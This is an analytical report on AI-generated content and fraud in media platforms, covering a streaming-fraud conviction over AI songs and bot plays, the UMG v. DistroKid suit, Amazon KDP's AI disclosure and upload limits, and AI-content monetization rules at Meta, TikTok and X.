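In 2018 Smith began working with the chief executive of an AI music company. Under a February 2019 contract, the company would supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. The files arrived with random names, and Smith gave them titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calm Baseball". By June 2019 he said he was earning about $110,000 a month, and he was asking for another 10,000 songs to spread the plays further.

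Prosecutors wrote that a billion fake plays across tens of thousands of songs would leave each song with only "a couple" of plays. This is wrong, since 50,000 songs would get 20,000 plays each. But the plays were spread over several services and years. At the 2017 rate, 10,000 songs would each get about 66 plays a day, and 200,000 songs would each get about three.

Spotify's minimum of 1,000 streams a year per song, introduced as the scheme was ending, limits how thinly a fraudster can spread plays there. But the limit is generous, since Smith planned about 241 million plays a year, enough to get about 241,000 songs past the minimum if all the plays were on Spotify.

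Spreading the plays across many songs kept any one song from standing out, but the total was still visible. In April 2023 Smith's songs had 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music, nearly nine times as many as Taylor Swift's whole catalog, according to Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs*. At the pace his bots kept in 2017, that many plays would take about 4,200 bots on YouTube Music alone. Checking the total for each payee should catch this, even though song-by-song checks could easily miss it. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that collects some songwriting royalties from US streaming services, stopped paying Smith around that time. His representatives replied that he had composed everything himself.

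### Eighteen months in prison

Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Prosecutors had put his takings at more than $10 million, but he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to the security company Bitdefender. On October 6, 2026, Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). The maximum was five years, and prosecutors had asked for nearly four.

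His lawyers argued that the scam had not really affected any artist, which is close to true for any single artist. Eight million dollars over seven years is about $1.1 million a year. Even if it had all come from a pool the size of Spotify's in 2024, a musician who earned $10,000 a year would have lost about a dollar a year. The total was still $8 million of other people's money. When losses are spread this thinly, no individual musician has a reason to investigate or sue, so that work falls to services, distributors and prosecutors.

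Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that a "perceived lack of a legal risk" encourages this kind of fraud. The group has a point. Forfeiture only takes back the proceeds, so deterrence depends on the length of the prison term and the chance of getting one, and Smith's was the first such conviction in the US. Denmark had already jailed a streaming fraudster, and an appeal court there raised the sentence from 18 months to two years. Two days after Smith's sentencing, Houghton (2026) reported in *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud* that the US Copyright Office had opened an inquiry into fake streams.

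### AI songs with listeners, and AI songs without them

Smith's crime was faking the plays. Uploading AI-made songs is generally allowed, as Heise's *AI streaming fraud* points out. Public debate about "AI slop" often treats fake plays and AI-made uploads as the same problem, but they need different rules.

| Song and plays | Example | Ban on royalties for AI songs | Rule against artificial streaming |
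|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made, real listeners | The Velvet Sundown | Applies | Does not apply |
| AI-made, fake plays | Smith's catalog from 2018 | Applies | Applies |
| Human-made, fake plays | The publicist's catalog | Does not apply | Applies |

A ban on royalties for AI songs would not have affected the early part of Smith's scheme, when he used human music. A request to declare AI use would probably have failed even after he switched to AI songs, since his representatives assured the Mechanical Licensing Collective in writing that his works were not AI-generated. Good detection software would have hurt him more, because it would have taken away his cheapest supply of songs, and he wrote, "I can't run the bots without content." He might then have switched to another source, such as sped-up or slowed-down copies of existing recordings.

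A rule against fake plays does not affect the income a popular AI band earns from real listeners. Deezer estimated that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated songs were fraudulent in 2025, but the share of songs or uploaders involved in fraud could be lower. A few operators with thousands of bots can produce most of the plays, while most uploaders have hardly any listeners, real or fake.

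### What the distributor knows

A distributor can see a customer's name, payment details, uploads, and earnings from every streaming service, so it can judge the customer well but has little basis for judging the plays. Each service can see which accounts played a song, from where, and for how long, but only on its own platform.

Smith's distributors therefore depended partly on reports from streaming services. A Manhattan distributor warned him about one song in March 2018. That October it told him that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to remove his releases everywhere. Its contract let it decide what counted as manipulation "in [its] sole discretion". By March 2019 Smith was working with another distributor, which also heard from a streaming platform that suspected fraud. Three months later he was making $110,000 a month. In 2023 he promised a third distributor, in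 Florida, that he would not engage in fraudulent streaming.

Charging a fee for each upload is one of a few ways a distributor can make this harder, and it works better against spam than against fraud. At a hypothetical $1 a song, Smith's extra 10,000 songs would have cost him $10,000, less than a tenth of his monthly income. A producer whose AI songs earn 60 cents each would lose 40 cents on every song.

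A charge for each track with fake plays would have been more of a problem for Smith, because spreading the plays over more songs would have raised his bill. If a service billed the distributor $10 per track, the distributor passed the bill on, and the service caught 10,000 of Smith's songs, he would owe $100,000, whether each song had 50 fake plays or 5,000. But an honest singer charged for a single track would lose the royalties from about 3,300 streams.

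AI declarations at upload, such as those behind Spotify's voluntary credits, are useful for labeling but do little against people who are already lying about who is listening. The heaviest penalty a distributor can impose is closing the account, which can end income from every service at once. This raises F, the cost of being caught in the break-even condition for uploading. But F falls quickly when another distributor will take the same customer, as Smith's history shows.

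### Universal Music v. DistroKid

A pending case in federal court in Delaware concerns how much checking a distributor must do. Universal Music Group sued DistroKid there on September 15, 2026, and called it an "AI-slop pipeline", according to the headline of Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'*. DistroKid says it delivers about 40% of all new music, for more than four million artists.

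*DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit* (Boles, 2026) describes two claims Universal makes against DistroKid. The first is copyright infringement. Universal says DistroKid kept distributing unauthorized sped-up and slowed-down versions of its recordings, and kept sending tracks to other services after acknowledging that it lacked the rights. The second is deceptive practice. Universal says DistroKid presents itself as an ally against slop and manipulation while flooding services with both. Universal also says the suit "is not about" AI music that is clearly labeled.

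Most of the money at stake seems to be in the first claim. Universal's exhibits list 1,000 recordings, and statutory damages for infringement run from $750 to $30,000 a work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The total could therefore range from $750,000 to $150 million. But a sped-up copy of a human recording can be made without AI, and an AI song that doesn't copy anyone's work may not infringe any copyright. The complaint about slop therefore depends heavily on what DistroKid said about itself. If the claim over those statements succeeds, a cautious distributor might check more or just promise less.

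DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case on December 4, 2026. It calls the charge of inadequate filtering "flat-out wrong". It says Universal has found only five examples of continued distribution out of tens of millions of recordings, all five involving tracks that no streaming service had flagged. This argument may be better suited to a trial, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss normally assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

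DistroKid also argues that it charges a flat fee and so earns nothing extra from heavy uploaders. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that it profits from each slop track, but a flat fee also makes additional uploads nearly free for the customer and gives the distributor little reason to spend money checking them.

DistroKid also argues, less convincingly, that inflated streams would benefit Universal more than any distributor, because Universal has about 35% of the market for recorded music. Since royalties come from a shared pool, Universal gains only if the fake plays are of its own recordings, and otherwise loses money. If Universal had 35% of genuine streams throughout Smith's scheme, its labels and artists would have lost about $2.8 million of the $8 million. DistroKid's stronger argument, reported in coverage that Boles cites, is that Universal's own distribution businesses, including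 CD Baby and FUGA, would face the same objections.

Boles also cites a count by the Streaming Integrity Initiative of 1,551 AI-made tracks submitted to its charts in early 2026. DistroKid had distributed 75.8% of them. Since DistroKid distributes 40% of new music, this would make a DistroKid track nearly five times as likely to be AI-made as one from elsewhere. The true ratio is uncertain because tracks that people submit to a chart are not a random sample. Better figures may come from another case. *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Universal and Sony, which are suing the AI music company Suno, filed a motion to make DistroKid reveal the scale of its AI uploads.

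Universal's response to the motion to dismiss is due on January 15, 2027. In an earlier case, Universal and others sued the distributor TuneCore and its parent, Believe, for at least $500 million. That case settled in April 2026 without a ruling on what distributors owe.

### One gate or many

Suppose a fraudster uses four services, and each has a 50% chance of catching the fake plays. If each service acts alone, the fraudster keeps half the income on average. If a report from any one of them makes the distributor close the account, the chance of losing everything is

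1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%.

The gain would be smaller in practice, because bots that fool one service are likely to fool others. Still, control at the distributor should deter fraud much better than four separate checks, provided that other distributors refuse the same customer. If they don't, the fraudster mostly loses only the time it takes to sign up elsewhere. Tidal's order to distributors not to deliver wholly AI-generated music has a similar weakness, since it depends on many companies checking equally well.

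The same arithmetic also harms honest musicians. If each service wrongly flags 1% of them, the chance that at least one of the four flags a given musician is almost 4%, and that musician then loses income from all four. A distributor that earns a small flat fee from a customer and fears damages of up to $150,000 a work also has good reason to remove a doubtful track. Dylan Smith (2026), in *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit*, reports that DistroKid began pulling certain tracks during the case, and asks how many of them were not AI-made.

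Musicians can also get fake plays without knowingly buying them. One might hire a promoter who promises real listeners but secretly uses bots, or a bot operator might play strangers' songs to make its accounts look human. The distributor would see the same suspicious numbers either way. When a platform accused Michael Smith in 2019, he lied, but his reply was much like what an innocent musician would have written. He said that he had used promoters who claimed to be legitimate, that nobody had shown him any proof, and that the platform was withholding his money without letting him defend himself.

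## Amazon: AI books, private disclosure and upload limits

Tidal and Deezer use software to detect AI songs, while Amazon relies more on what self-publishers tell it and on a limit on how many books they can release. Users of its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), must declare AI-generated content to the company. Since September 2026, they can add only two new titles a week in each format. Amazon still sells declared books, and its guidelines set no lower royalty for them. These rules don't cover Amazon Music, which gets songs from labels and distributors under separate terms.

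### What authors must declare

Amazon's *Content Guidelines* require publishers to tell the company about AI-generated text, images or translations when they release a new book or republish one they have edited. Content is "AI-generated" if an AI tool created it, even if a person made "substantial edits afterwards". It is "AI-assisted" if a person created it and used AI only to brainstorm or to edit, check or improve it. Publishers don't have to disclose AI-assisted work.

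Amazon introduced the rule in September 2023 and has not changed it since. In November 2026, IndieAuthor Weekly wrote that KDP had tightened its AI rules. Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software, then compared 94 archived copies of the guidelines with the live page and found the same AI section in all of them (*95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023*, 2026).

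| Book | Amazon's category | Must the author declare it? | Would a text detector notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist writes a draft and has AI polish every sentence | AI-assisted | No | Quite possibly |
| AI writes a draft and a novelist rewrites most of it | AI-generated | Yes | Perhaps not |
| A novelist publishes a machine translation of her own book | AI-generated | Yes | Uncertain |
| A novelist puts an AI-made cover on a book she wrote | AI-generated image | Yes | No |

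The categories depend on whether a person or AI produced the first version. If AI changed half the words in the first novel and the second novelist replaced 90% of the AI draft, the second book would contain more human wording but would still be the one that counts as AI-generated. Neither a reader nor a detector can tell from the finished book who produced the first version, so Amazon would need drafts or other records. The guidelines allow it to request more information before a book goes on sale.

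It is also unclear how much AI can "improve" a text before it has created a new one. A novelist who gives a chatbot a rough chapter and gets back a thousand extra words might not know which category applies. The rule for translation is clearer, because AI translations must be declared even if a bilingual editor corrects them. The guidelines also require translated books to credit the translator, but don't specify whom to name when AI did the translation.

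### What buyers see

Authors declare AI use to Amazon, but buyers can't see the declaration. According to Self Pub Hub's *KDP AI Rules 2026*, AI books carry no public badge. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) found no disclosure on any of the 14,419 self-published novels they studied, many of which contained AI text. The novelists may still have followed Amazon's rule by telling the company privately.

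*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews of technical and trade nonfiction in which customers suspect that AI wrote the book.

Keeping the declaration private probably makes authors more honest, since they lose no sales by telling Amazon the truth. But they have little reason to declare AI use if nobody checks. In November 2023, the small publisher Luminare Press (2023) thought Amazon was only gathering information and expected it to start flagging undeclared content later.

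Amazon can remove a book that breaks its guidelines, and the author can appeal. Amazon can also close the author's whole account. *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors* (Umstattd, 2026) describes cases in which Amazon removed every book an author had published, suspended or kept the unpaid royalties, and gave a vague explanation or none.

### From three books a day to two a week

Amazon lowered its limit on new titles to three a day in September 2023. It wouldn't disclose the previous limit, according to Gizmodo. Publishers Weekly's *KDP will limit daily number of new titles* quotes Amazon as saying it had not "seen a spike in our publishing numbers" but wanted to prevent abuse.

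Holloway (2026) reports in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* that a limit of ten titles followed in 2025, and that Amazon cut it to two titles per format per week on September 21, 2026. An author can therefore publish two books a week, each as an e-book, a paperback and a hardcover. The change does not affect books already on sale. Amazon did not mention AI in the announcement, but Holloway considers AI the obvious reason for all these limits.

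The 2023 limit of three titles a day allowed 1,095 a year, while the current limit of two a week allows 104. If a producer made an average of $20 on each e-book, an invented figure, the most they could earn from a year's uploads would fall from $21,900 to $2,080. Amazon can enforce the limit without an AI detector, and it applies equally to people who lie about using AI. It doesn't affect a novelist who writes two books a year, but a small press moving 60 older e-books to Amazon would need 30 weeks, unless Amazon grants one of the exceptions it has offered to publishers with many titles.

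The limit is still too high to affect most people who write with AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the most prolific authors in their sample released dozens of books a year, which is within the limit of two a week. One exception is the romance novelist known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a year. If she published them all from one account, the limit would cut her output roughly in half.

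The upload limit also does not restrict how many people publish. The Blog Herald's *Self-publishing produced roughly one hundred thousand ebooks a month before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the monthly number of new e-books had passed 300,000 by late 2025. That is about 69,000 a week, which 35,000 accounts could reach by publishing two each per week. Opening extra accounts may become harder because Amazon has begun asking authors to verify their identity, according to its *KDP Help Center Home*.

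Amazon's competitor Kobo screens books instead of limiting how many people can upload. Holloway notes that Kobo's chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, told the industry that the company rejects 45% of the titles people try to upload. Screening can stop a bad book from an author who publishes only one, but it leaves Kobo to decide which books deserve to be sold.

### How payment by the page rewards volume

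Amazon pays authors in Kindle+, formerly Kindle Unlimited, from a monthly fund divided according to pages read. Self Pub Hub's *KENP Structure Explained* puts the rate for US authors in December 2025 at about $0.0048 a page. For example, a fund of $48 million divided among 10 billion pages would give that rate. An author would then earn about $1.44 when a subscriber finished a 300-page novel.

Ana and Ben are two invented authors. Ana publishes one 300-page novel in a year, and 2,000 subscribers finish it:

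2,000 × 300 × $0.0048 = $2,880.

Ben publishes 100 AI-written novels, which the current limit allows. Each attracts 200 subscribers, who all give up after 60 pages:

100 × 200 × 60 × $0.0048 = $5,760.

Ben earns twice as much as Ana, although nobody finished any of his books. He loses money when his books bore readers, since he would have earned $28,800 if they had all read 300 pages. But if each draft costs him almost nothing, publishing more books is easier than writing better ones.

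Unlike Spotify, Amazon lists no minimum audience in its terms for Kindle+, so a book whose only reader stops after ten pages still earns about five cents. Amazon has capped payment at 3,000 pages per customer for each title, according to a copy of its help page in Pharmaceutical Intelligence's *Royalties in Kindle Unlimited and Kindle Owners’ Lending Library* (2019), and Vappingo's *Kindle Unlimited Page Reads* (2026) still lists that cap. The cap limits earnings from one very long book but has no effect on a hundred books of ordinary length.

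Ben's books may also reduce Ana's income. If AI books added a billion page reads and the fund stayed at $48 million, the rate would fall to about 0.44 cents and Ana would earn $2,618. She would lose nothing if Amazon raised the fund to $52.8 million, but authors can't predict whether it will.

Authors benefited from publishing quickly before AI. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) reports that Hart told the Guardian Amazon's algorithm favors authors who release a book at least once a month, and that Hart knew of some who employ more than a dozen ghostwriters. AI gives the same advantage to people who can't afford ghostwriters.

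### How many books are AI-made

Estimates vary by category and method. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, cites an Originality.AI study of religion books. The company sells AI detection software.

| Books | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14,419 genre-fiction e-books released from January 2023 to March 2026 | Pangram 3.3, on the full text | 20% had more than a quarter of their text flagged, and 15% had more than half |
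| More than 2,000 religion books released over 12 months | Originality.AI | 63% flagged as likely AI-written |

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* also cites an estimate that more than half of all 2025 releases contained AI text. The fiction study's figure is lower partly because it excluded books that hardly sold, which may well include a large share of the AI-made ones. The study also covers earlier years, when AI novels were rarer.

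Pangram's published tests put its false-positive rate at 0.04% and its false-negative rate at 0.14%. Those rates apply to single texts, while Chakrabarty and colleagues had the software check each novel in many short passages. If a human-written novel has 250 passages and the false-positive rate holds for each, the chance that Pangram flags at least one is

1 − 0.9996²⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The 17% of books with only a little flagged text could therefore include quite a few written without AI. The 20% figure is much more reliable, because Pangram would have to misclassify at least 63 of the 250 passages, which is practically impossible unless it consistently misclassifies a particular author's style. However, the study counts a passage as flagged unless Pangram labels it human-written, so a human draft heavily polished with AI might end up in the AI group even though Amazon would call it AI-assisted.

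Rogelberg gives no error rate for the religion study, but the result would hold even if the rate were fairly high. If the detector caught every AI book and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the true share would still be 61%.

The 20% of novels with substantial AI text accounted for only 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue around their release. But their share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one brought in $643,000 in a year, before Amazon's commission. One author name had $1.7 million in revenue from only eight AI books, so not everyone who succeeds with AI relies on publishing many books.

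It is harder to establish whether these books reduce human authors' income. Over about three years, the number of books in the sample that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, but quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. This comparison probably overstates the damage. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so the average book was older by the end of the period, and most novels sell best soon after release.

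The study's better evidence compares sales from the same period around each book's release. Among books with no AI text, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genre groups. It rose by 35% in the eighth group (fantasy, supernatural and horror), where AI had spread least. This pattern would be expected if AI books were crowding out human ones, but the researchers call it an association because genres also rise and fall for other reasons.

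The study also found that human-written books' lead in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with more titles on Kindle Unlimited. Ana's problem would lead us to expect that result. But the sales data don't separate subscribers' reading from ordinary purchases, so the study can't show that page payments caused the smaller lead.

### Imitations, summaries and unsafe guides

Amazon's 2023 rules followed complaints about particular books. Sumability's *Amazon Limits Authors to 3 Books Per Day to Curb AI Content* mentions unsafe AI-generated content and suspected AI books falsely listed under the name of Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry. Luminare Press, which wrote that Amazon had removed books in several well-known cases, suspected that the problem was widespread.

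Amazon deals with such books mostly through rules that don't mention AI. Its guidelines prohibit content that infringes someone's rights or misleads customers, and a false author's name can do either. Outside the US, they also ban unauthorized summaries and study guides of copyrighted books. An AI-written summary that appears days after a new biography could therefore be acceptable in the American store but not in the British one.

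Amazon's guidelines have no specific rule on dangerous errors, such as an AI-written mushroom guide that calls a poisonous species edible. Amazon could remove the guide as content that is "typically disappointing to customers" or under its general power to reject inappropriate material. YouTube, by contrast, denies ad revenue to AI personas that give health advice. The author's declaration of AI use would not warn the guide's readers, because Amazon doesn't show it to them.

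Imitation can also be spread across a whole book. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases that appear in at most five books indexed by Google and nowhere in a large copy of the web. These phrases covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books, compared with 37.7% in the 50 top-earning books without AI text and an average of 19.1% in award-winning novels. The measure shows overlap with many earlier books but doesn't prove that an author copied any of them.

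### Amazon's own narrators and translators

KDP offers authors two AI tools in beta: Virtual Voice, which turns an e-book into an audiobook with a synthetic narrator, and Kindle Translate. Virtual Voice became more important on October 22, 2026, when Amazon added audiobooks to the Kindle+ subscription in the US. Robinson (2026), in *Is Kindle+ Paying You Less for Page Reads?*, reports that a Virtual Voice audiobook is included in Kindle+ automatically if the e-book is in KDP Select, the program behind the subscription.

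Amazon pays for listening and reading from the same fund. Robinson worries that the new audiobooks will lower the rate for page reads. If the audiobooks added 10% to the number of paid pages and Amazon didn't enlarge the fund, a single rate for reading and listening would drop by about 9%. Amazon pays only for the first reading or listening, which limits the effect. Caron (2026), in *Kindle+ for Authors*, expects the change to be neutral or good for authors who take advantage of it.

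Outside the subscription, Amazon pays authors a lower royalty on audiobooks that use its synthetic narrator. Caron reports that the royalty on Virtual Voice audiobooks stays at 40%, while the rate for authors who publish exclusively through ACX, Audible's audiobook marketplace, rises from 40% to 50%. The difference is $1 on a $10 audiobook. At that price, an author who paid a human narrator $2,000 would need 2,000 sales to recover the fee from the higher royalty alone, unless the human voice attracted more listeners.

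Amazon promised visible labels on the output of both tools when it launched them, in 2023 and 2025. A novel translated with Kindle Translate should therefore carry a label that buyers can see, whereas a novelist who used another company's AI translator would disclose that only to Amazon.

### The dispute over public labels

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, wants buyers to be able to see which books are AI-generated. Amazon has not given a clear public reason for keeping authors' declarations private. A spokesperson told Rogelberg that the company removes books that violate its guidelines, "whether AI-generated or not", which suggests that Amazon cares more about a book's content than how the author made it.

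Publishing the declarations also raises practical objections. A single "AI" label would treat a human-written novel with an AI cover like a novel that a chatbot wrote, so Amazon would need separate labels for text, images and translations. The labels would also depend on authors' honesty. If 20 of 100 books were AI-written and only six were declared, 14 of the 94 unlabeled books would still be AI-written. A buyer who avoided labeled books would reduce the chance of getting an AI-written book only from 20% to about 15%. And if the labels hurt sales, fewer authors would admit to using AI.

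The Guild also runs Human Authored, a certification scheme that gives writers a seal for books that a person wrote. Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) reports that the union's almost 3,000 members can now use the seal too, provided they use AI only for tasks such as research and outlining. Honest authors have more reason to apply for a seal that could help sales than to accept a label that could hurt them. But buyers can infer very little from a missing seal, since many human authors will never apply.

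Austrian publishers rejected an "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires disclosure. This could work well for a publisher that edits the manuscript, knows the author and can refuse to pay for a book that breaks the agreement. Amazon also has a contract with every KDP author, but it receives too many books to know most of those authors as well.

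## Meta, TikTok and X: bonuses that reward AI content, and attempts to withdraw them

Amazon pays authors for pages read, so a book earns little unless people keep reading it. Meta, TikTok and X pay for the attention that posts attract, and on Facebook and X a post can be a single picture that took a minute to generate. Meta and X have tried to stop rewarding some of this material, but neither has excluded work just for being AI-generated. Meta mainly penalizes copying and missing labels, while X suspends creators over one narrow type of video.

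### What a viral post earns on Facebook

Facebook used to run separate payment schemes for ads in videos, ads on Reels (its short videos) and performance bonuses. The bonus suited producers of AI images because it rewarded a post's performance and didn't require a video with ads. Facebook has since merged the schemes into one program, according to *2026臉書內容營利月賺兩萬真的還假的？* (張, 2026), a contributed article on a Taiwanese news site. Creators can express interest, but Meta decides whom to admit.

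*How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) studied 125 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One post with such an image got 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Facebook also showed these images to people who didn't follow the Pages. Some Pages sent visitors to low-quality websites, and others advertised products that didn't exist or tried to collect personal details, so these Pages could make money without any bonus from Meta.

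There is little reliable data on the size of the bonuses. 張 says most creators earn $1 to $4 per thousand views, but also that 6 to 10 million views a month may bring in NT$10,000 to NT$20,000 (roughly $300 to $650), which is only five or six cents per thousand views. The rates may differ because the higher one covers only views that qualify for payment.

In a case from the Philippines in May 2026, a new Page called PH News Now posted videos of an AI-generated news anchor who promised schoolchildren up to 10,000 pesos in aid that didn't exist. *Truth, a casualty in Meta’s content monetization program* (Docot, 2026), an investigation for the fact-checking organization VERA Files, found six clips, each uploaded twice, with more than 1.5 million views in total. If Meta paid for all those views, they would have earned $1,500 to $6,000 at the higher rates and less than $100 at the lower one. The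 anchor also asked parents to register through an online form, so the people behind the Page may have wanted something other than a bonus.

Docot also found at least five other Pages that kept their monetization status although fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged them for disinformation. Two of them had been monetized since 2019, before image generators were widely available. Meta's problem of paying for false content therefore predates AI, which mainly made the content cheaper to produce.

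### Original, but not necessarily human

Meta announced its main rule against copying on July 14, 2025, a day before YouTube renamed its rule on mass-produced videos. Under Meta's *Combating Unoriginal Content to Protect and Elevate Creators* (2025), accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's videos, photos or text without permission or meaningful changes temporarily lose access to monetization. Meta also reduces the distribution of everything they share, so the penalty goes well beyond lost income from the copied posts.

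The rule followed a campaign against spam, which Fortune described as reducing views and monetization for accounts that game Facebook's distribution. Meta acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement in the first half of 2025.

In March 2026 Meta expanded its definition of originality. *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (Meta, 2026) defines content as original if the owner of the Page or profile filmed or produced it directly. A Reel that uses someone else's content can qualify if the creator appears on screen and adds something new, such as analysis. Adding captions or a border, changing the speed, or describing what is already visible isn't enough. Accounts that keep posting mainly unoriginal content may lose recommendations and monetization, but they can appeal.

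This definition doesn't require a person to have made the images, and neither the 2025 announcement nor the 2026 one mentions AI. Someone who generates 50 new pictures of imaginary orphans every day produces them "directly", in the ordinary sense of the word, and copies nobody's post. A human editor who strings together other people's clips without adding much does break the rule. Meta could still act against the orphan pictures as spam, but it has little reason to do so under the originality rule.

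Meta says that views of original Reels, and time spent watching them, approximately doubled between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. It also says that it removed more than 20 million accounts impersonating large creators in 2025, and that reports of such impersonation fell by 33%.

These figures provide little information about AI content. Original Reels can be AI-made, so some of their growth could come from synthetic video. Meta also doesn't say how much total viewing of Reels grew. If it doubled too, original Reels gained no share from copies. The 33% fall in reports is better evidence that the campaign against impersonators worked, since removing accounts doesn't by itself reduce the number of new ones.

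### Disclosure in exchange for recommendations

On December 2, 2026, Meta announced that Facebook and Instagram will stop recommending realistic AI-generated content if Meta detects it and the creator hasn't labeled it. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook expands AI disclosures* that Facebook will notify creators, who can restore a post's eligibility by disclosing the AI use or can ask for a review. If a creator repeatedly fails to disclose AI use, Facebook will restrict the whole profile or Page. Facebook will also limit the reach of Pages that regularly show an AI-generated person without an "AI-generated Page" label.

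The rule covers photorealistic images as well as video and audio. Meta's earlier guidance required labels for realistic video and for songs with AI vocals. A picture of a person riding a bull, one of Meta's examples, needed no label because Meta "does not require a label for images". The kind of image that DiResta and Goldstein studied in 2024 therefore did not need a label. Lacsina reports in *Posting AI images on Facebook or Instagram?* that cartoons and minor edits remain exempt and that Meta admits it can't identify all AI content.

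Labeling a post won't by itself reduce its reach. Producers therefore have less to lose by disclosing AI use than on Spotify, where an artist who discloses an AI persona drops out of recommendations by default. A producer could still post without a label and add one only after Meta notices. The post would lose some recommendations in the meantime, and these may be the most valuable ones if it gets most of its views early. Page-wide restrictions make this tactic riskier to repeat.

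This rule should lead more producers to label their AI content, provided Meta catches enough of those who don't. It gives them no reason to make less AI content, because a labeled picture can still be recommended and, if the account is in the monetization program, still earn a bonus.

### TikTok pays for longer videos

TikTok launched its Creator Rewards Program in 2024 to pay for original videos longer than a minute. Applicants needed 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the previous 30 days. TikTok said it would calculate rewards from originality, how long people watched, search value and engagement. None of these criteria sets a separate rate for AI-made video. The length requirement made AI videos more work to produce, because most video generators at the time produced clips of only a few seconds that someone had to assemble.

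The labeling rules were part of TikTok's general guidelines, which apply whether or not a creator is paid. The September 2025 version required labels on AI-generated or heavily edited content showing realistic scenes or people. It also banned some AI content even if labeled, such as invented crisis events and fake news reports made to look as if they came from authoritative sources. TikTok could remove videos that broke these rules. Repeated violations could also put a creator's income at risk, because the rewards program required an account in good standing.

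### X's rule on war videos

On March 3, 2026, after the US and Israel went to war with Iran, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that creators who posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing that they were AI-generated would lose their share of revenue for 90 days. A further violation would end payment permanently. This was X's first rule requiring any disclosure of AI use, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*. 404 Media noted that the rule does not by itself stop anyone from sharing the videos.

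For the suspension to apply, X has to establish only that a video shows an armed conflict, that AI generated it, and that the creator didn't disclose this. X doesn't have to judge whether the video is good, as YouTube does under its rule on repetitive content, or whether AI made all of it, as Tidal does under its ban. X kept the rule when it changed payment programs in September 2026, and the current terms in its *Original Content Rewards Program* combine the rule with other conditions. The table applies those terms to invented posts.

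| Post | Suspension under the conflict rule | Payment for the post |
|---|---|---|
| AI video of a missile strike, undisclosed | 90 days, then permanent | None |
| The same video, disclosed | No | Possible, if it is original and not misleading |
| AI photo of the strike, undisclosed | No, the rule covers only videos | None if X judges it misleading |
| Video game footage presented as the strike | No, AI didn't make it | None if X judges it misleading |
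| AI video of an invented earthquake, undisclosed | No, it shows no armed conflict | None if X judges it misleading |

The second row is less certain because X also refuses to pay for content that someone "created or posted using automated means". Read literally, this could exclude every AI-generated video. The disclosure requirement would then do little to protect a creator's income from the video itself, so X probably means bots that post without a person's involvement.

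### Catching the undisclosed videos

X looks for signals in a file's metadata, which can show which program made it, and in Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and rate. X displays a note only after people who have disagreed in the past rate it "helpful". This protects creators from a group that wants to demonetize them, but many accurate notes never appear.

Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, tested the second signal on posts about the Iran war. Mantzarlis found 11 posts with helpful notes about unlabeled or misleading AI images and videos, and together these posts had more than 36 million views. Another 38 posts, with 47 million views, had proposed notes that X did not display because too few people had rated them. If X had relied on helpful notes alone, it would have caught 22% of the 49 posts, which accounted for about 43% of the total views.

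The true detection rate could be higher, because metadata might have exposed some of the other 38, or lower, because the sample leaves out every AI fake that nobody wrote a note about. The sample also includes images, which X's rule doesn't cover. Mantzarlis tested one of X's detection methods, using notes published by the night before Bier's announcement, so the results can't show whether creators changed their behavior afterward.

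There was little early sign that posters had changed their behavior. *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, by Chopra, Dubey and Pestre of the news agency AFP, appeared about a week after the announcement. In it, Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, said the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI content about the war. A video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper in flames stayed online with more than two million views after its poster ignored Bier's request to label it. X did not respond when AFP asked how many accounts it had demonetized.

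A week is a short time to judge a rule with a 90-day penalty. But without a count of suspensions, outsiders can't tell whether producers were ignoring the rule despite X's enforcement or X was hardly enforcing it.

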